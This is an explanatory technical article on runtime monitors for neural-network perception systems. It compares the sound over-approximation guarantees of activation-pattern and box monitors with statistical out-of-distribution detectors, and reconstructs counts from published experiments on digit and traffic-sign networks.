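# Sound over-approximation and statistical guarantees in runtime monitors for neural network inputs

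## What does the monitor check, and what kinds of guarantee are being compared?

A runtime monitor checks each input to a system, or the system's reaction to it, during operation and raises a warning when the check fails. Neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules, now handle much of the perception in automated driving, and researchers are testing them for aircraft landing. For one family of monitors, engineers run the training data through the finished network and record how its internal units respond. In operation, the monitor warns whenever a new input produces a response outside that record. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed a version that records which units switch on and which stay off. They argued that such a monitor is easier to certify than statistical alternatives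 because a warning always means that the response was not in the record.

### Why a network needs a monitor

Developers can count a network's errors during testing because every test image has a label, but the images it processes on the road have none. A conventional monitor can compare the pressure in a tank with a limit, but when a camera network reports an empty lane, there is no independent record of what the lane contains. In their tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) conclude that monitors can detect perception errors only indirectly. They list four methods: using a second sensor, applying background knowledge such as the laws of motion, checking consistency from one video frame to the next, and inspecting the network's own decision mechanism. Activation-pattern monitors use the last method.

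The network's confidence in its output is a poor substitute for a monitor. For the same tutorial, Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of the pictures, the output was a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

In the 2018 paper's traffic example, the network classifies a scooter as a car. The monitor has no access to the true label, so it can only report that the network's internal response to the scooter matches nothing in the record for cars, which is a reason to trust the decision less. Cheng and colleagues saw a second use for these reports. If unseen patterns become frequent, the data in operation may have drifted from the training data, and the development team may need to update the network.

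### Layers, neurons and activation patterns

A trained network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer turns the input, a long list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, into another list, which the second layer turns into a third, and so on. If g₁, g₂, …, g_L are the layers and x is the input, the network computes g_L(…g₂(g₁(x))…). In a classifier, the final list has one number per class, and the decision is the class with the largest number. Training sets the layers' parameters, which stay fixed afterwards.

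Each entry in one of these lists is the value of one neuron. In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a non-linear function to the sum. The usual function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces all others with zero. A neuron is on if its sum is above zero and off otherwise.

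Suppose a layer of three neurons receives the numbers (1, 2):

- Neuron A has weights 0.5 and −1 and constant 0.2. Its sum is 0.5 − 2 + 0.2 = −1.3, so it is off.
- Neuron B has weights 1 and 0.4 and constant −0.3. Its sum is 1 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.5, so it is on.
- Neuron C has weights −0.5 and 0.6 and no constant. Its sum is −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7, so it is on.

The layer's activation pattern for this input is the string 011. If the incoming numbers are (2, 4) instead, the sums become −2.8, 3.3 and 1.4, and the pattern is again 011, because it records only which neurons responded, not how strongly. Cheng and colleagues interpret each neuron's value as the intensity of some feature of the input, so that a one marks the feature as present and a zero as absent.

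Real layers are wider. The digit classifier in the 2018 paper ends with layers of 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons, followed by ten outputs. The monitor checks the 40-neuron layer, which has 2⁴⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.1 trillion.

### Why the monitor watches a layer near the output

A monitor could in principle record the raw images and skip the network. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, calls it impossible to build a compact set directly on pixel values. That is perhaps too strong, since a list of each pixel's darkest and brightest values would be compact. But a set with those limits would admit almost any picture, because nearly every pixel takes nearly every brightness across a large collection of photographs.

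The argument for monitoring late layers is based on what their neurons respond to. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs and projected the strongest activations of each layer back into pixel space. Neurons in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to parts such as dog faces, and those in the fifth to whole objects in varied poses. When they shifted, scaled or rotated images by small amounts, the first layer's values changed dramatically and the top layer's changed much less. This matters for a monitor that compares new responses with old ones, because a car that appears two pixels further to the left should not count as something new.

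*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) provides similar evidence from normalizing flows, models that assign every image an exact likelihood. A flow fitted directly to the pixels of clothing pictures assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. The flows had mostly learned that neighboring pixels resemble one another, which is true of nearly every picture. Training them on high-level features extracted from the images improved detection. This evidence about activation monitors is indirect, because flows are statistical models and store no set of patterns, but both face the same difficulty with pixels.

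More recent comparisons mostly support the late layer. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, tested how well each layer of seven vision models separated familiar images from foreign ones. The final layer was usually the best single choice and early layers were weak, but averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers often did better than the final layer alone. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes early layers as good candidates for detecting changes in how a scene looks when its content stays the same, and describes choosing the right layer for a given kind of change as still difficult. Both papers score numerical outputs rather than on/off strings, so it is uncertain how far their rankings carry over to activation patterns.

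Monitoring an inner layer also changes what a warning means. An image may look valid at the pixel level and lead to a confident output without activating the features that the network relies on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives this case as the reason to monitor the internal representation separately from the input and output. However, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that an anomaly inside the network may come from a strange input or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and that the monitor cannot distinguish the two.

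### The claim of 2018

Cheng and colleagues compared their monitor with detectors that other groups had built by machine learning to catch inputs that an attacker has altered to mislead a network. Their monitor stores a sound over-approximation of the recorded patterns, which is a set that contains all of them and possibly others. If the monitor reports an unseen pattern, they wrote, "the occurrence is always genuine". They called this a "sure guarantee" and contrasted it with an "almost-sure" one, which they considered the best that statistical machine learning can provide. They concluded that the sure guarantee makes certifying the monitor for safety purposes "relatively easier".

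Their reason was the black swan, an event that nobody's data contained. In automated driving, the test set will very probably deviate from the real world, which makes a probability estimated on it hard to certify. Cheng repeated this reasoning two years later and described soundness as a clear argument for understanding, certifying and officially approving such a monitor.

### Sure, almost sure, and with high probability

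A number drawn uniformly at random from the interval [0, 1] illustrates how the terms differ.

That the number lies between 0 and 1 is *sure*. There is no possible draw for which it fails.

The number *almost surely* differs from 0.5, meaning with probability one. A single point has no length, so the probability of drawing it is zero. But 0.5 is in the interval, and it is as possible as whichever number comes up.

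The statement that the number exceeds 0.05 holds *with high probability*, in this case 0.95. The general form is "with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ is the stated probability of failure allowed. Here δ = 0.05, so the statement fails about one time in twenty.

Let Ω be the set of all possible outcomes, P the probability distribution over them, and A the set of outcomes for which a statement is true. The statement is sure if A = Ω, almost sure if P(A) = 1, and true with high probability if P(A) ≥ 1 − δ. Sureness does not depend on P. Now suppose the random draw is faulty and returns exactly 0.5 one time in ten, but otherwise behaves as before. The number still surely lies between 0 and 1, but it now differs from 0.5 with a probability of only 0.9. This is a simple case of the black-swan argument. Cheng and colleagues distinguish the two traditions of monitor in the same way in their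 2023 tutorial. Monitors built by abstraction assume no distribution for the neuron values and require only that the stored set enclose all the values from the data.

Comparing sound guarantees with "almost-sure" ones slightly overstates what statistics can offer. Almost-sure results typically concern infinite sequences. If a fair coin is tossed forever, tails will almost surely appear, but after any finite number of tosses there is still some probability that every toss was heads. Engineers can only test a finite number of inputs. Suppose a monitor gives no warnings on 1,000 held-out images, meaning images that weren't used to train the network or build the monitor. If the images are independent draws and the true warning rate on such images is one in a thousand, the probability of seeing no warnings is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The absence of warnings therefore does not establish, even almost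 surely, that the true rate is zero.

A finite sample usually supports a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, the 2023 tutorial describes a method that forecasts a system's future course and uses calibration data to decide whether a safety rule will hold with at least that probability. For activation patterns, sure and almost sure guarantees differ little. A layer of 40 neurons has a finite number of patterns, and if each has a probability above zero, any almost sure statement about the pattern is also sure. The difference that matters in practice is between a sure guarantee and one that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

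### Three meanings of "false alarm"

The literature uses "false" in at least three senses when describing alarms, so whether "always genuine" means that the monitor gives no false alarms depends on which sense is meant.

In a driving system designed for dry roads in daylight, glare from a low sun might switch a few neurons on or off while the network still correctly reports the car ahead. The monitor warns because the resulting pattern is not in the record.

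An *unseen-pattern false alarm* is a warning that a pattern is unseen when the record contains it. Here the record does not contain the pattern, so the warning is not a false alarm of this kind.

It is, however, an *in-domain false alarm*, meaning a warning on an ordinary input from the conditions the system was designed for. These conditions, called the operational design domain, can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. Cheng uses "false alarm" in this sense when he reports that monitors on a test track gave warnings although the vehicle was inside its domain and nothing strange was happening. He gives 1% as an example of a rate too high for automated driving.

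The warning is also a *correct-decision false alarm*, because the network was right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this meaning of "false alarm" is the one that matters for safety, because a monitor is meant to reject wrong predictions and let correct ones through.

Small changes to the scene pull the meanings apart. In every row below the pattern is absent from the record and the monitor warns.

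| Scene | Is the pattern in the record? | Is the scene outside the design conditions? | Is the network wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in low sun, reported as a car | No: genuine alarm | No: false alarm | No: false alarm |
| Scooter on the same dry road, reported as a car | No: genuine alarm | No: false alarm | Yes: justified alarm |
| Car on a snow-covered road, reported as a car | No: genuine alarm | Yes: justified alarm | No: false alarm |

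These divergences occur in real data. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images for a runway detector against the range of aircraft positions and attitudes in its design domain, and only 7,868 of them, about 64%, fell inside. A monitor built on the full set would have accepted patterns from well outside the domain. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that training sets also often contain examples that the trained network misclassifies. Cheng and colleagues recorded patterns only from correctly classified training images, sorted by class, so their monitor can correctly raise an alarm on a training image that the network misclassified.

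The phrase "unlike the training data" also has no precise boundary. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. These figures don't determine the step at which the images became unlike the training data. Guérin and colleagues conclude that the only data unambiguously inside the training distribution are the training data themselves. By contrast, a monitor can check membership in a stored record with a lookup.

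The 2018 claim concerns only unseen-pattern false alarms. A sound monitor never gives these, but soundness does not establish how many in-domain or correct-decision false alarms it gives. The "small false-positive rate" in Cheng and colleagues' abstract refers to detecting misclassifications, so they had to measure it on a test set.

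## Why can a sound monitor never call a recorded pattern unseen?

Engineers build a sound monitor's stored set by starting with the recorded patterns and only adding to them, so no recorded pattern can end up outside the set. This guarantee depends on what went into the record, and on the deployed network producing the same values as it did when the engineers built the monitor.

### Building the 2018 monitor

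After training, Cheng and colleagues run every training image through the network again. If the network classifies an image correctly, their algorithm adds the activation pattern to a set for that class. A digit classifier therefore has ten sets, one per digit.

The network first classifies the new image, and the monitor then searches only the set for the predicted class, so "unseen" means unseen for that class. If the network predicts a 7, a warning means that no correctly classified training image of a 7 produced this pattern. A training image of a 1 may have produced it, because two inputs can switch on the same neurons to different degrees and end up in different classes.

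A set containing only the recorded patterns tends to be too strict, since the pattern for an ordinary 7 may differ from every recorded one by a single neuron. Engineers therefore choose a whole number γ, and the algorithm enlarges each set so that the monitor accepts every pattern within Hamming distance γ of a recorded one. Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two patterns differ.

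The enlargement uses an operation from logic called existential quantification, which turns one position of the string into a wildcard. A string belongs to the result if the original set contains it with either a 0 or a 1 in that position. The 2018 paper's example has three neurons and one recorded pattern, 001:

- A wildcard in the first position gives 001 and 101.
- A wildcard in the second position gives 001 and 011.
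- A wildcard in the third position gives 001 and 000.

Together these make {001, 101, 011, 000}, the enlarged set for γ = 1. A second pass over this set adds 111, 100 and 010, and a third adds 110. The set then contains all eight possible patterns, so the monitor can never warn.

Forty neurons allow far more patterns, about 1.1 trillion. One recorded pattern has 40 neighbors at distance 1 and 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 at distance 2, so it grows to 41 patterns at γ = 1 and 821 at γ = 2. Even if each of the 60,000 images in the digit training set had its own pattern and none of the enlarged groups overlapped, the ten sets together would hold about 49 million patterns at γ = 2, less than 0.005% of the total. A random string of 40 bits would almost certainly trigger a warning. But images don't produce random strings, so this fraction doesn't measure how often the monitor warns in practice.

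### Storing the patterns in a decision diagram

Cheng and colleagues store each set as a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that tests one neuron at a time and ends in either "in the set" or "not in the set". It saves space by storing a test only once when several routes lead to it. For the set {001, 101, 011, 000}, the diagram works as follows:

- If neurons 1 and 2 are both off, the pattern is in the set, whatever neuron 3 does.
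- If exactly one of neurons 1 and 2 is on, the pattern is in the set only if neuron 3 is on.
- If neurons 1 and 2 are both on, the pattern is not in the set.

The routes 01 and 10 lead to the same test of neuron 3. The diagram needs four tests (one for neuron 1, two for neuron 2 and one for neuron 3), while a full tree would need seven. A lookup tests each neuron at most once, so for a 40-neuron layer it takes at most 40 steps, however many patterns the set contains.

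The diagram's main weakness is its memory use. Its size depends on the order in which it tests the neurons, and Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial that finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every large case. The 2018 paper puts the practical limit at around 200 neurons, but Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling report in *Outside the Box* (2019) that they ran out of memory on an 8 GB machine when they tried to build such a monitor for an 84-neuron layer.

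In a traffic-sign network with an 84-neuron layer, Cheng and colleagues monitored only 21 of the neurons, and only for the stop sign. They chose the neurons with the greatest influence on the score for that class. In the last layer before the output, these are the neurons with the largest weights, positive or negative. Leaving a neuron out has the same effect as a permanent wildcard in its position, so it also enlarges the stored set. With 63 neurons left out, each stored string matches 2⁶³ full patterns.

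A monitor can store patterns without a diagram. The 2023 tutorial describes a later detector that keeps every recorded pattern in a plain array and uses a graphics processor to compare a new pattern with all of them in parallel.

### Storing the range of each neuron

Henzinger and colleagues record how strongly neurons respond instead of whether they are on. For each class, their monitor stores the lowest and highest value that each neuron reached on correctly classified training inputs. With two neurons these limits form a rectangle, and with more neurons a higher-dimensional box. In their worked example, five training inputs of one class give these values:

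| Training input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.39 |

The box runs from 0 to 0.04 for neuron 1 and from 0.27 to 0.39 for neuron 2. If a new input gives (0.10, 0.30), neuron 1 is above its limit, so the monitor warns, and none of the five training inputs can have produced this pair. If another input gives (0.04, 0.39), the monitor accepts it, although no training input produced this pair either. The 0.04 came from input 2 and the 0.39 from input 5.

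A box for 40 neurons takes 80 numbers, two bounds per neuron, however large the training set is. But the box also contains empty space, where no training responses fall. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this space by grouping similar responses within each class into clusters and fitting one box to each cluster.

Neither kind of monitor is stricter in every case. The five inputs above have the on/off patterns 11 and 01, so a pattern monitor would accept (5, 5), which is far outside the box. But if the recorded values were (0, 1) and (1, 0), the box would also contain (1, 1), whose pattern 11 is not in the record.

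### The proof, and the failure of its converse

Let V be the set of recorded patterns for a class and M the set that the monitor stores for it.

1. V ⊆ M, because the algorithm begins with V and every wildcard keeps the strings that were already there.
2. If the monitor warns about a pattern p, then p is not in M. If p were in V, it would also be in M by line 1, so p is not in V.

The same argument works for boxes, since a box contains every value used to compute its minimum and maximum. The argument uses no probability and assumes nothing about future inputs. Henzinger and colleagues state as a proposition that the monitor always accepts the network's prediction for an input used to build the monitor.

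The converse, that every pattern in M is also in V, is false whenever M contains anything extra. In the three-neuron example, M contains 101 although no training image produced it. A pattern that raises no alarm may therefore still be missing from the record. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running a second detector in parallel to catch foreign inputs that land inside a box.

The monitor in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) similarly pairs two searches to find earlier inputs close to a new one. A decision diagram narrows the search quickly but can return false matches, which a slower, exact search then removes.

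Henzinger and colleagues also prove a stronger result for converged boxes, which no further input from a known class would enlarge. A warning from a converged box proves that the input does not belong to the predicted class, not merely that it is absent from the record. However, convergence depends on every possible input of that class, so no finite data set can confirm it. In their experiments, they approximated convergence by adding the test images of the known classes to the data used to build the boxes.

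### Why the direction is reversed from program analysis

Over-approximation is a standard tool of static program analysis, which looks for errors in a program without running it. There it prevents missed errors but causes false alarms. In a monitor, over-approximating the set of recorded patterns prevents false alarms on those patterns but can cause the monitor to miss unseen ones.

Suppose a variable x in a program can only be 1 or 3, and the program divides by x − 2. An analyzer might store the possible values as the interval from 1 to 3. This interval contains 2, so the analyzer warns of a division by zero that can never happen. If the program divides by x − 5 instead, the analyzer gives no warning. The absence of a warning proves that x − 5 is never zero, because the interval contains every value x can take and does not contain 5.

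Suppose 1 and 3 are the recorded values of a neuron and the monitor stores the same interval. If a new input gives the value 2, the monitor doesn't warn, although 2 is not in the record. If it gives 5, the monitor warns, and the warning is certain to be correct. The extra value 2 causes a missed warning here, rather than the false alarm it causes in the program analysis, because the monitor warns when a value falls outside its set, while the analyzer warns when its set contains something dangerous.

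This matters because "sound" has a reassuring meaning in neural network verification. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and as complete if it reports every true property. The property is usually a form of safety, for example that no small change to an image alters the network's decision. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies a certifier that overestimates how sensitive a network is to such changes, so it sometimes makes the conservative error of failing to certify a safe image.

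An activation monitor checks whether a pattern is unseen, so it makes a mistake when it fails to report an unseen pattern. To prevent this, the stored set M must contain only patterns from the record V, or M ⊆ V. To also prevent the monitor from reporting recorded patterns as unseen, M must equal V exactly.

In one arrangement, a box monitor provides a guarantee when it raises no alarm. The 2023 tutorial explains that engineers can first try to prove that no combination of values inside the box leads the remaining layers to a specified dangerous output. If they succeed, the proof applies in operation whenever the monitor finds the values inside the box. A larger box makes the proof harder and can make it fail, which is the usual drawback of over-approximation in program analysis. The guarantee covers only the dangerous outputs that the engineers specified, and it doesn't establish that the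 input resembles the training data.

### What soundness is worth by itself

The guarantee does not depend on enlargement, since storing exactly the recorded patterns is just as sound. Enlarging the set reduces warnings on new inputs. In the digit experiment, raising γ from 0 to 2 cut the share of validation images that triggered a warning from 7.66% to 0.6%.

Choosing γ, which determines how large the stored set is, requires an assumption about the data distribution that the proof does not need. Cheng and colleagues increase γ step by step on labeled validation images until a warning is also likely to indicate a misclassification, and they expect these images to have the same distribution as the data in operation. If that expectation is wrong, each warning still correctly reports an unseen pattern, but the chosen γ may be much too large or too small to be useful.

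The coarsest possible monitor accepts every pattern. It is sound because it never warns, and so never warns wrongly, but Cheng and colleagues describe an abstraction this coarse as "not useful". Soundness alone therefore cannot distinguish a well-designed monitor from one that accepts everything.

### Statistical monitors can have the same guarantee

A statistical detector can easily provide this sure guarantee too, although the 2018 paper contrasts it with what statistical machine learning can offer. Such a detector gives each input a score s(x), which is higher for stranger inputs, and warns when the score exceeds a threshold τ. If engineers set τ to the highest score among the recorded inputs, every recorded input has s(x) ≤ τ and is accepted, so the two-line proof applies with M = {x : s(x) ≤ τ}. The score can come from a fitted probability distribution, the distance to the nearest training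 example, or a second neural network, because the proof doesn't depend on how the score is computed.

Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) built such a monitor in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks*. They summarize the network's inner layers as a few features, divide each feature's range into intervals, and fit a Bayesian network, which models how the probability of each feature interval depends on the intervals in the layer before. The monitor flags an input as an outlier only if the Bayesian network gives it a probability of exactly zero. Every input used to fit the Bayesian network has a probability above zero, so the monitor never flags one, which is why Berthier and colleagues call their abstraction sound. If the cut-off were a small positive probability instead, the monitor could flag rare training inputs, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

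Many statistical monitors are deliberately designed without this guarantee. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues calculate the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's values for each class, and treat values within about two standard deviations of the mean as normal. If the values follow a bell curve, this range includes about 95% of the recorded values and excludes the other 5%.

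Suppose a neuron had the value 1 for nine training images and 2 for a tenth. A box for this neuron runs from 1 to 2 and contains all ten values. The mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so a Gaussian monitor that allows two standard deviations either side of the mean has a normal range of 0.5 to 1.7. That range excludes the recorded value 2, yet includes 0.5, which is below every recorded value. If the engineers widened it to three standard deviations, it would run from 0.2 to 2.0 and contain all ten values, so the Gaussian monitor would be sound for this neuron.

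Hashemi and colleagues' monitor counts the neurons whose values fall within their normal ranges and warns if there are too few. One out-of-range neuron isn't enough for a warning, because with 40 neurons and 5% of values cut off at each, the average training image would be outside the range on two of them. In their experiments, they set the required count so that a chosen fraction of familiar data would pass, and the rest would trigger warnings. Setting it to the lowest count for any recorded input would restore the guarantee that no recorded image triggers a warning.

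The same choice arises with the simplest detector, which warns when the network's confidence in its answer falls below a fixed value such as 0.9. Henzinger and colleagues point out that this detector is a special case of a box on the output layer, with limits of 0.9 and 1 for the predicted class. Because those limits don't come from the data, a training image that the network classifies with a confidence of 0.85 would trigger a warning. The same image would not trigger a warning if the lower limit were set to the lowest recorded confidence.

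Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) combine the two traditions in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. They also fit boxes to clusters of training data, but one of their scores counts how many of an input's monitored values lie outside the limits of the best-fitting box for its predicted class. An input inside any of that class's boxes therefore scores zero. With a threshold of zero, the method is the ordinary box monitor. With a threshold of three, the monitor accepts inputs with up to three values outside the limits, and it remains sound because the inputs used to build the boxes still score zero.

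The guarantee that a monitor never calls a recorded pattern unseen therefore depends on whether its boundary encloses all the recorded data. Both formal and statistical methods can meet or fail this condition, so the contrast drawn in 2018 was too broad. The 2023 tutorial comes close to this view when it describes the two research communities as differing in how they create the decision boundary.

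There is also a reason to cut off extreme values. If the boundary must enclose every recorded input, the most extreme input determines where it lies, and that input may be a blurred or damaged image.

### Conditions on the record

The guarantee covers only the inputs that contributed to the record. The 2018 digit network classified 99.34% of its 60,000 training images correctly, so the algorithm left out the other 400 or so. A warning about one of these images would be true in the sense of the proof. But in the abstract of the 2018 paper, a warning means that the decision "is not based on the training data", which would be misleading for these images.

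Other versions record patterns from different sets of inputs. The 2023 tutorial defines one record that holds every pattern from the data set, even if the network misclassified the input. Henzinger and colleagues leave out misclassified inputs because their experiments suggested that this reduces missed alarms. Yahiaoui and colleagues mention the option of also leaving out inputs that the network classified correctly but with low confidence. Each of these monitors can be sound, but a pattern's absence from the record means something slightly different for each.

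### Conditions on the arithmetic

Line 1 of the proof also assumes that a recorded image produces the same pattern in operation as it did when the engineers built the monitor. This requires the same weights and preprocessing, so if they retrain the network or change how the software crops or brightens images, they have to rebuild the record.

The guarantee also requires the network to use the same arithmetic when patterns are recorded and when they are checked. Computers round the result of nearly every calculation with fractional numbers, so the order of the steps can change the answer. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic when worked from left to right, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. Rearranged as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it gives 1. A neuron that computed this sum would be off in the first case and on in the second.

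Differences in ordinary networks are far smaller, but they are common. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi computers. With the standard software, its outputs were identical on all four. When they changed only the software component that carries out the calculations, on the same computer, the outputs changed for all 1,000 test images. On average, about 15 of the 23 stored binary digits still agreed in the outputs, but fewer than three agreed after the first layer. None of the predicted labels changed, so an accuracy test would have missed the difference. The researchers warn that such differences carry over to anything that uses the network's continuous values, including anomaly scores.

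A pattern monitor is affected only when a neuron's sum is so close to zero that the drift changes its sign. A tight min–max box is more exposed, because each of its limits is a recorded value. If the value that set an upper limit comes out slightly higher in operation, the monitor rejects a recorded input. The box in the 2023 tutorial has a margin δ on each side, which preserves the guarantee if δ is larger than the drift. Hamming enlargement also helps, because a recorded pattern with up to γ flipped neurons is still in the stored set, though enlargement adds nothing to soundness when the arithmetic is exact.

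Research on verification shows that the assumption can fail badly when somebody exploits it. Szász and colleagues built digit classifiers with a hidden trigger that depends on the precision of the arithmetic. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the verifiers they tested detected such a trigger reliably, although many compute bounds that are sound for the network in exact arithmetic.

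Murray's results are more reassuring for untampered networks. A search for false certificates on three normally trained image classifiers found none at the usual perturbation sizes. Murray then added large constants to the digit classifier that cancel out in exact arithmetic but magnify the rounding errors. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. The search found no false certificates for the untampered networks because their rounding errors happened to be tiny, but the certifier never checks the size of those errors.

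A monitor is in a better position than a verifier here, because its guarantee concerns a finite list of values that the network has actually produced. If engineers build the record on the same hardware and software that they deploy, and if that system always repeats a calculation in exactly the same way, rounding does no harm. The second condition is not automatic:

- *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports an operation that gave identical results in 10,000 runs on NVIDIA hardware, but three different results in 10,000 runs on AMD hardware with the same input.
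- *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that software often runs calculations in parallel or merges layers to save time, which can change the order of operations.
- Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that one software package accepted their request for a particular calculation component and then used a different one without reporting an error.

Integer arithmetic avoids much of this. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra converted their classifier to 8-bit integers, its outputs were identical in every configuration they tried. They caution that the result does not carry over to all processors, because some x86 chips, the type in most desktop computers, use an instruction that can make the outputs differ.

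Because the record is finite, engineers can also check the guarantee directly by running every recorded image through the deployed system and confirming that it raises no warnings. If the system repeats its calculations exactly, this tests the guarantee completely, with no sampling error.

### Conditions on the data

The proof applies to every recorded pattern, including those from mislabeled pictures. Suppose someone has labeled a picture of a scooter as a car, and the network has learned to classify it as a car. The algorithm counts the picture as correctly classified and adds its pattern to the set for cars. The monitor then gives no warning when the network classifies another scooter as a car, if that scooter's pattern is within distance γ of the recorded one. The algorithm leaves the picture out if the network's classification differs from the wrong label. But this excludes few mislabeled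 pictures when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, and the traffic-sign network in the 2018 paper matched 99.98% of them.

A corrupted image can do more damage to a box than to a set of patterns. In a 40-neuron layer with γ = 2, one bad image adds at most 821 of the 1.1 trillion possible patterns. In the two-neuron example, one image that drove neuron 1 to 9 would stretch that neuron's range from 0–0.04 to 0–9, and the monitor would then accept any value in that range if neuron 2 stayed within its limits. Clustering can contain the damage if the bad image ends up in its own cluster.

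More data cannot correct a faulty item in the stored set because, as Henzinger and colleagues note, additional inputs can only enlarge the set. The monitor keeps accepting the item until somebody finds it and rebuilds the set without it.

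## How often are the alarms right on new inputs, and what is missed?

Soundness does not determine how often a monitor warns about new inputs that the network handles correctly, or how many of the network's errors the monitor misses. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues tested seven settings of their monitor, and in six of them most warnings were about correct decisions.

### The 2018 results as counts

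The tests used two networks, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. For each network, Cheng and colleagues built the monitor from the training images, increased the enlargement distance γ in steps, and ran labeled validation images through it. At each step they reported the percentage of images that triggered a warning and the percentage of these flagged images that the network had misclassified. An error here means a misclassification, so a warning about a correctly classified image is a correct-decision false alarm.

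The paper gives percentages but no image counts. The standard digit set, MNIST, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 others. If Cheng and colleagues used all 10,000 for validation, the published error rate of 1.19% means 119 misclassified images, and the other percentages also correspond to almost exactly whole numbers of images.

| γ | Warnings | Warnings about errors | Warnings about correct decisions | Errors missed |
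|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 100 |

*Digit network; counts reconstructed from the published percentages.*

All 766 warnings at γ = 0 are genuine in the sense of the 2018 claim, because none of those patterns was in the record for the predicted digit. But the network had classified the digit correctly in 684 of these cases (89%).

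Enlarging the stored set to γ = 2 removes 643 of these false alarms and adds 63 missed errors. Raising γ from 0 to 1 removes about 14 false alarms for each additional missed error, but raising it from 1 to 2 removes fewer than five.

Enlargement also changes what an engineer can infer from a warning or its absence. At γ = 2, about 32% of the images with a warning are errors, compared with 1.19% of all images, so a warning is a strong reason to doubt the network's output. The absence of a warning is only weak evidence that the output is right, because 100 of the 9,940 images without one are errors. That rate, 1.01%, is hardly better than having no monitor. At γ = 0, the error rate among images without a warning is 0.40%, but the monitor warns on one image in 13.

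For the traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues monitored only the stop sign. The smallest number of images that fits all eight published percentages is 240. Multiples of 240 would also fit but are less plausible, because the data set's 12,630 test images average about 294 for each of its 43 classes.

| γ | Warnings | Warnings about errors | Warnings about correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 8 | 71 |
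| 1 | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| 2 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

*Stop-sign monitor; counts reconstructed on the assumption of 240 images.*

The best figure in the paper, that 54.54% of the warnings at γ = 3 point to a misclassification, is then 6 out of 11. With so few warnings, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is roughly 23% to 83%. For the digit monitor's 19 out of 60, it is roughly 20% to 45%. Both intervals are too wide to justify reporting the rates to two decimal places.

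The paper does not give enough information to calculate how many stop-sign errors the monitor missed. The published error rate of 3.27% matches the network's 96.73% accuracy over all 43 signs, and the rate for stop signs alone may be quite different. But enlargement can only remove warnings, so at γ = 3 the monitor must have missed at least two of the eight errors it caught at γ = 0.

These figures also call for caution because they come from the validation images, which Cheng and colleagues propose using to choose γ. The setting that looks best on those images may do so partly by chance, and an engineer would need a third set of labeled images to check. The paper doesn't compare the monitor with another detector, so it doesn't show whether the network's own confidence would have exposed the same errors. Cheng and colleagues also tried the monitor on a network that selects the vehicle ahead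 for highway driving, but reported no rates for it.

### Clustered boxes and foreign classes

Henzinger and colleagues tested whether a monitor detects inputs from classes the network was not trained on. They trained each network on only the first few classes of a data set, built the monitor from the same images, and then ran the test images of all classes through both. For example, a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 would also receive the digits 5 to 9. It can only output a digit from 0 to 4, so it misclassifies every image of the other digits.

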